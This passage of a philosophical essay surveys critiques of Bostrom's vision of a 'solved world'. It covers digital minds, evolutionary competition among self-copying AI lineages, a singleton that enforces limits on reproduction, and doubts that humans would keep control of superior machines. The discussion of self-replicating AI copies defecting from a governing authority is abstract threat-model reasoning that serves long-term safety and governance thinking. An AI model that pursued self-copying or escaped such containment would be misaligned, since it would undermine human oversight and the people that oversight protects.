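The same concern applies to digital minds in general. Shah, in *If our future is to count as a utopia*, quotes Bostrom as saying that we cannot allow "a massive oppressed class of hyper-sentient, uncomfortable digital beings". Avoiding this could restrict how much cheap labour humans get from machines. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also raises the possibility of "super-patients", beings whose interests deserve much greater moral consideration than a human's because their moral status is higher. Some philosophers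 dispute this idea, holding that no status can exceed the full moral status of a human. If super-patients are possible, humans might have to give up some of their own abundance for them.

Some goods can also come only from a particular person. Bostrom told Bi that a robot might be better than a parent at every part of the job, and even look exactly the same, but replacing the parent would lose the value of continuing that relationship. He thinks this could be true even if nobody noticed the difference. On Clearer Thinking he said that, similarly, some traditions wouldn't count as continued if people built robots to perform the rituals. Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

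Bostrom also suggests that people could deliberately create a need for a particular person, by caring whether a friend does something personally. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest.

### Limits people would choose

People in a solved world could also choose not to use some of their technology, just as golfers don't carry the ball to the hole. In his *Book Review*, Alexander applies this idea to climbing Everest. A climber today could hire a helicopter, and a utopian could ask to be teleported to the top, but everyone would know this was cheating.

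Alexander doubts that rules could save sport. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift, and a championship might depend on who had missed a training session for their mother's funeral. If competitors had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Organisers could ban such advantages, but they would first have to define an unfair advantage and then monitor everybody closely enough to enforce the ban. Some of this seems too pessimistic, since chess players still care a great deal about beating each other even though they can't beat computers. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer defeated the world champion in 1997.

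Some climbers might feel that climbing Everest didn't count without a real risk of death. For them, Bostrom mentions zones where utopia is suspended. These zones would lack the machines that rescue people everywhere else, and anyone who died there would really be dead. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom mentions the idea almost in passing and doesn't develop it.

Alexander asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts, while dying, that they regret their choice and want to be saved. A safe word agreed beforehand would solve this, but a climber who can call for help at any time isn't running the risk they came for. Without a safe word, society would have to let people die while they begged for a rescue that would take almost no effort. The dying climber also knows what it is like to be in the crevasse, which they didn't know when they consented to the risk.

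Alexander leaves open whether zones without a safe word should be legal. He also wonders whether utopians would have their own Amish, who farm knowing they will go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. Adults could agree to live like that, but a child born on one of those farms would face the same risk without having agreed to it.

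## Whether such a world could exist and would be ours

Utopians could choose hardship by farming without a safety net or climbing without a rescue service. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks hardship would return even if nobody chose it, because anything that multiplies eventually competes for space.

### One lineage is enough

As Schwitzgebel points out in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, evolution requires only that some individuals leave more descendants than others and pass on the traits that make the difference. Neither condition requires genes. An AI system that could copy itself and keep its copies to a stable design would found a lineage. If copies appeared faster than they disappeared, their numbers would grow exponentially. Once there were several lineages, or one had split into branches, those that reproduced fastest would take a growing share of everything.

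People who don't care about reproducing would still have to live among those who do. In Schwitzgebel's example, somebody may want only to turn one mountain into candy, but ten thousand other superintelligences have different plans for it. Moving away helps only for a while, and those who stay near the starting point will feel the crowding most. Today's low birth rates don't reassure him, since they could be a temporary lull. He also thinks a general agreement to stop competing would hold only until one exponentially growing lineage appeared.

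Schwitzgebel does not predict war. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and it might favour benevolence, loyalty or great artistic taste. Superintelligences might work together on vast, beautiful projects. That would make the future more attractive, but it wouldn't bring back the solved world, because partners in a project still have to contribute something. He even sees a benefit in competition, since it would provide plenty of the difficult and important work that Bostrom worries utopians would lack. But only those able to compete would get this benefit. Someone with an ordinary human mind would have almost nothing to offer in a contest between superintelligences, and could end up both redundant and poor.

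Bostrom (2004) had raised much the same worry two decades earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined uploaded people who compete by handing their mental work to specialised software, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive labour, because love, jokes and games no longer help anyone survive. He didn't claim that either would happen, only that we have no strong reason to think evolution will avoid them.

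Bostrom's remedy is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that it could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a self-enforcing moral code. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. Anything smaller would be inadequate, because a country that taxed its most efficient producers to protect a pleasant way of life would fall behind a country that didn't, and selection would operate between countries instead of within them.

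Bostrom thinks a singleton that tried to stop dangerous variants from ever arising would fail. Good error correction could almost eliminate copying mistakes, but people also change by learning, enhancing themselves and combining mental modules. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Preventing all of that would require freezing society. He therefore wants the singleton to change incentives by taxing outsourcing, subsidising the kinds of mind we value and banning only the most dangerous types.

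The singleton would have to maintain this control for as long as anyone could reproduce. Bostrom regards enforcement over cosmic distances and millions of years as basically a technical problem. Settlers would leave with a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one requiring them to give their offspring the same desire. Safety checks would improve along with technology, and the probability of defection would approach zero.

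Approaching zero isn't quite enough, as a simple illustration (not Bostrom's) shows. Suppose the chance that somebody defects is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The probability that nobody has defected after N generations is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

After a thousand generations, the singleton's probability of surviving is about one in a thousand. If the risks in successive generations were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability would never fall below one half. Both sequences approach zero, but the singleton has a decent chance of lasting only with the faster one. If the number of colonies were growing, the risk per colony would have to fall faster still, because each new colony could also defect.

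A single defection wouldn't necessarily restart the race, though. When Schwitzgebel writes that one lineage would set the whole world racing again, he assumes that the lineage can get resources. If other people owned and guarded all the matter nearby, a rogue copy on one computer couldn't grow much. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom also suggests that strict property rights might confine fast breeders to resources their rivals didn't already own.

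The dispute depends on whether designers can copy goals reliably through many generations, and whether an established society can contain a newcomer it didn't anticipate. Researchers could learn something about copying goals by experimenting on AI systems long before anyone settles space. Containment depends on the balance between attack and defence, which is much harder to study in advance.

Bostrom admits that a singleton could be terrible. If one country goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its neighbours can set a better example. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to make any of this possible. Bostrom writes that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable forever. He nevertheless thought that one would more likely than not form eventually.

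In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) prefers a messy, plural world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being, so anyone who favours a singleton bears the burden of proof. This is a good reason to fear a singleton, but it is weaker evidence that a plural world could stay comfortable, because no past plural society has contained people who could quickly copy themselves.

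Bostrom is torn about the surveillance that a singleton might use. He told Clearer Thinking that his gut sides with the punks against the state bureaucracy, but that he probably doesn't know what would make the future go best. If Schwitzgebel is right about what happens by default, the book's premise of good government includes not only honest officials and sensible laws but also a worldwide authority, or some equally effective means of containment, that never lapses.

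### New problems for old

Calum Chace doubts that people will reach a solved world, because whenever they have met a challenge, they have uncovered several new ones. He expects this to continue, though he grants that the past is an unreliable guide. He prefers "protopia", the technology writer Kevin Kelly's name for a world that keeps getting slightly better.

Kelly (2026) argues in *Protopia* that more powerful inventions bring more powerful problems. Ships brought shipwrecks, and cheap food brought obesity. He expects AI to bring the greatest problems yet. He defines progress as creating 1% or 2% more than we destroy each year and letting the difference compound, which gives people more choices over time. Three hundred years ago, most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or a baker.

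Kelly thinks this process never reduces the number of problems, but their number matters less than their size. Obesity is a serious problem, yet hardly anyone would exchange it for famine. The eradication of smallpox left a few laboratories with samples to guard, which is a much smaller problem than smallpox. Suppose that every solution creates new problems that together are 90% as big as the old one. Counting the original problem as 1, the total work is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10 and is therefore finite. If the new problems together were on average at least as big as the old one, the work would never end. Kelly's examples don't establish which of these is true.

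Even if the work never ended, the world could still count as solved in Bostrom's sense, because machines could keep fixing one another's side effects without help from people. To refute Bostrom, Chace and Kelly would have to show that there will always be new problems that people can handle and machines can't. History is a poor guide to that, because for nearly all of it people had no machines that could take over their thinking.

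The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson objects to the idea of technological maturity. He argues that every new idea is a combination of older ones, so the supply grows as people use it. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, or about 10³⁰ combinations in groups of any size. Jurvetson adds that some processes, such as evolution, are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out where they will lead is to run them, or a simulation about as complex. He therefore thinks nobody will ever finish exploring the universe.

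Jurvetson particularly dislikes one of the book's few forecasts, which he believes is patently false. Bostrom thinks life will probably be most interesting, in an objective sense, around the time superintelligence arrives. It might stay that way for a decade or so and then become steadily less interesting, because the most important discoveries may already have been made.

Technological maturity, however, concerns how much control people have over nature, which can be limited even if the supply of new ideas isn't. Engineers could keep designing new heat engines forever, but an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can never turn more than 40% of its heat into work. Jurvetson acknowledges that Bostrom allows for increasingly insignificant discoveries, so they disagree about how much the later ones would matter. Existing fields provide evidence for both views, since explorers have no more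 continents to find but mathematicians show no sign of running out of deep questions.

An endless supply of discoveries wouldn't make people useful again. Jurvetson himself quotes Bostrom's remark that other minds and mechanisms would make such discoveries far more efficiently than we could.

Jurvetson's point about timing is harder to answer. He expects AI to produce abundance long before anyone can edit a brain or greatly extend a life. To enhance the brain, engineers would have to work out how it functions, which he considers much harder than building an AI of comparable complexity. A trial of life extension might take a century, and regulators would restrict the experiments. If he is right, people could live for generations in a solved world that isn't plastic, as prone to boredom as they are today and unable to change that.

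Bostrom could answer that superintelligence would shorten the wait, and that games, traditions and purposes that friends give us don't require changing the brain. So the book would still be useful despite the delay, but the parts about redesigning ourselves would be much less relevant to the first people who need its advice.

### Who would be living there

Robin Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. The less capable can sometimes keep control, as when the law protects a child's inherited estate even though plenty of adults could manage it better. But adults wrote that law for children who would grow up to be like them, whereas the machines in Bostrom's world would remain far more capable than the humans who depended on them. Every new generation of machines would also have to go on respecting human wishes.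 Bostrom supposes that the alignment problem has been solved, so humans would start out in control, but Hanson doubts that this would last for the next million years.

Hanson also doubts that the inhabitants would share Bostrom's values, which he associates with leftist academics in rich Western societies. People from other times and places might care more about honour, hearing the lamentations of those they had conquered, or having a vast number of descendants. He compares the book's outlook to that of people in the Soviet Union who wanted to find aliens because they assumed that such clever beings would be communists.

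This is a little unfair to Bostrom. In the Clearer Thinking interview he described "quiet values", which pressing needs hide from us as sunlight hides the stars. His examples include honouring one's ancestors and upholding traditions, neither of which is especially leftist or academic. Still, a solved world couldn't satisfy every wish on Hanson's list, because conquest requires people to conquer and a limit on births would prevent anyone from having unlimited descendants. Of these wishes, natural selection most directly favours the wish for many descendants, so if nobody interfered, the population might come to share it.

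Autopotency could make values change much faster, because people could alter in a day what now takes several generations, but it could also stop values from changing at all. In his 2004 paper Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which someone about to modify their own mind gives trusted friends the authority to reverse the change if the earlier self wouldn't have approved. An uploaded person could give this authority to a copy of themselves. With enough of these pacts, a society might preserve the values of one century for a very long time, and Hanson's evidence from history would no longer be a good guide. This may not be desirable, since a pact made in 1700 might have reversed changes of mind that most of us are now glad people had.

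Arena Magazine's reviewer, Ginevra Davis, objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. She calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* could rule a solved universe while keeping the biology and desires it evolved on the African savanna. She argues that people who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to. She expects its inhabitants to be mostly non-biological minds and other new forms of life, and wonders which world Bostrom is writing about.

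The book does include minds unlike ours, since one of its main characters is a space heater that becomes superintelligent. The Independent also reports that Bostrom's utopia is meant for any conscious being, AI included. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said we presumably wouldn't want to insist that humans go on in exactly their current forms for millions of years. But accepting that the inhabitants would be strange still leaves open what their lives would be like. Someone who has never needed a job, a parent or a night's sleep may not miss what a solved world takes from us. Much of the book therefore seems to be about the first few generations, and about anyone later who declines to change.

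A world of strange beings could still be ours in the sense of containing what we care about. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom considers it morally unimportant whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He fears a society with nobody conscious in it. Schwitzgebel discusses philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that superintelligent AI might lack consciousness because it would find everything too easy to need effortful conscious thought. He replies that competition would give even superintelligences hard things to do. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, competition instead works against consciousness, because it rewards minds that stop doing their own thinking. To settle this, we would need to know what consciousness does for a mind and whether an unconscious system could do the same job with fewer resources.

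### Comfortable and far from the best

Suppose all this goes well, so that the competition is under control and the inhabitants are conscious and happy. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that such a future could still miss most of its possible value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates the chance that humanity survives this century from the quality of the future if it does. To illustrate, he supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving, but that the future we then get is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Perfecting either factor while leaving the other alone would add:

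Certain survival: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The best feasible future: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

On these numbers, which he says are close to his own views, making the future better could gain 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all those risks.

MacAskill's "common-sense utopia" is a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. It would be a wonderful improvement on today's world, but he thinks that improvement might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future people could achieve. In one essay in the series, he and Fin Moorhouse consider value as a product of several factors. If a society got seven independent things 70% right, it would achieve only 0.7⁷, or about 8%, of the possible value. It might, for example, be rich, peaceful and fair to humans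 but treat its digital minds badly.

The 10% figure is hard to test because it depends on a scale for comparing a pleasant future with one that nobody can yet describe. A common-sense utopia may be close to the best possible future if value levels off once everyone has a good life, but it could be almost worthless by comparison if value keeps rising with the number of happy minds. MacAskill also concedes that improving the long-run future may be less tractable than preventing catastrophe, and concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

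Bostrom's assumption of good government can mean two things. If it means that people use AI mostly for good and don't oppress one another, a future with 10% of the possible value could satisfy it. If it means that they make nearly the best use of their powers, then Bostrom has assumed that somebody already knows what a good future contains, the question he wrote the book to help people think about. His hope that some future group will read the book before deciding suggests the weaker meaning, with a government that can still consider that question.

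That is close to what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what it is. Such a society would probably face very little existential risk, leave room for many moral views, and make major decisions after careful reflection. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision today.

Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, gives visions of utopia a larger role, arguing that averting apocalypse isn't enough. But given the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. Humility matters even more under a singleton, because if its plan were wrong, no rival society could offer a better one.

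*How to Make the Future Better*, from MacAskill's research organisation Forethought, recommends measures that would reduce this danger, including preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, delaying decisions about space and making new global governance explicitly temporary. An expiry date is a sensible protection against a bad singleton, but a good singleton would have to restrain reproduction without a break. If its authority lapsed for even a few years, settlers could leave at close to the speed of light and nobody could catch them.

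Bostrom's 2004 paper suggests a partial solution, since he allows a singleton to postpone settling space until it has the technology to remain stable. A temporary authority could start by keeping everyone in one solar system and preventing runaway copying there, and leave larger decisions for later. But it would have to renew at least those two rules each time they expired, and the people with the most to gain from a race into space would have a reason to vote against renewal.
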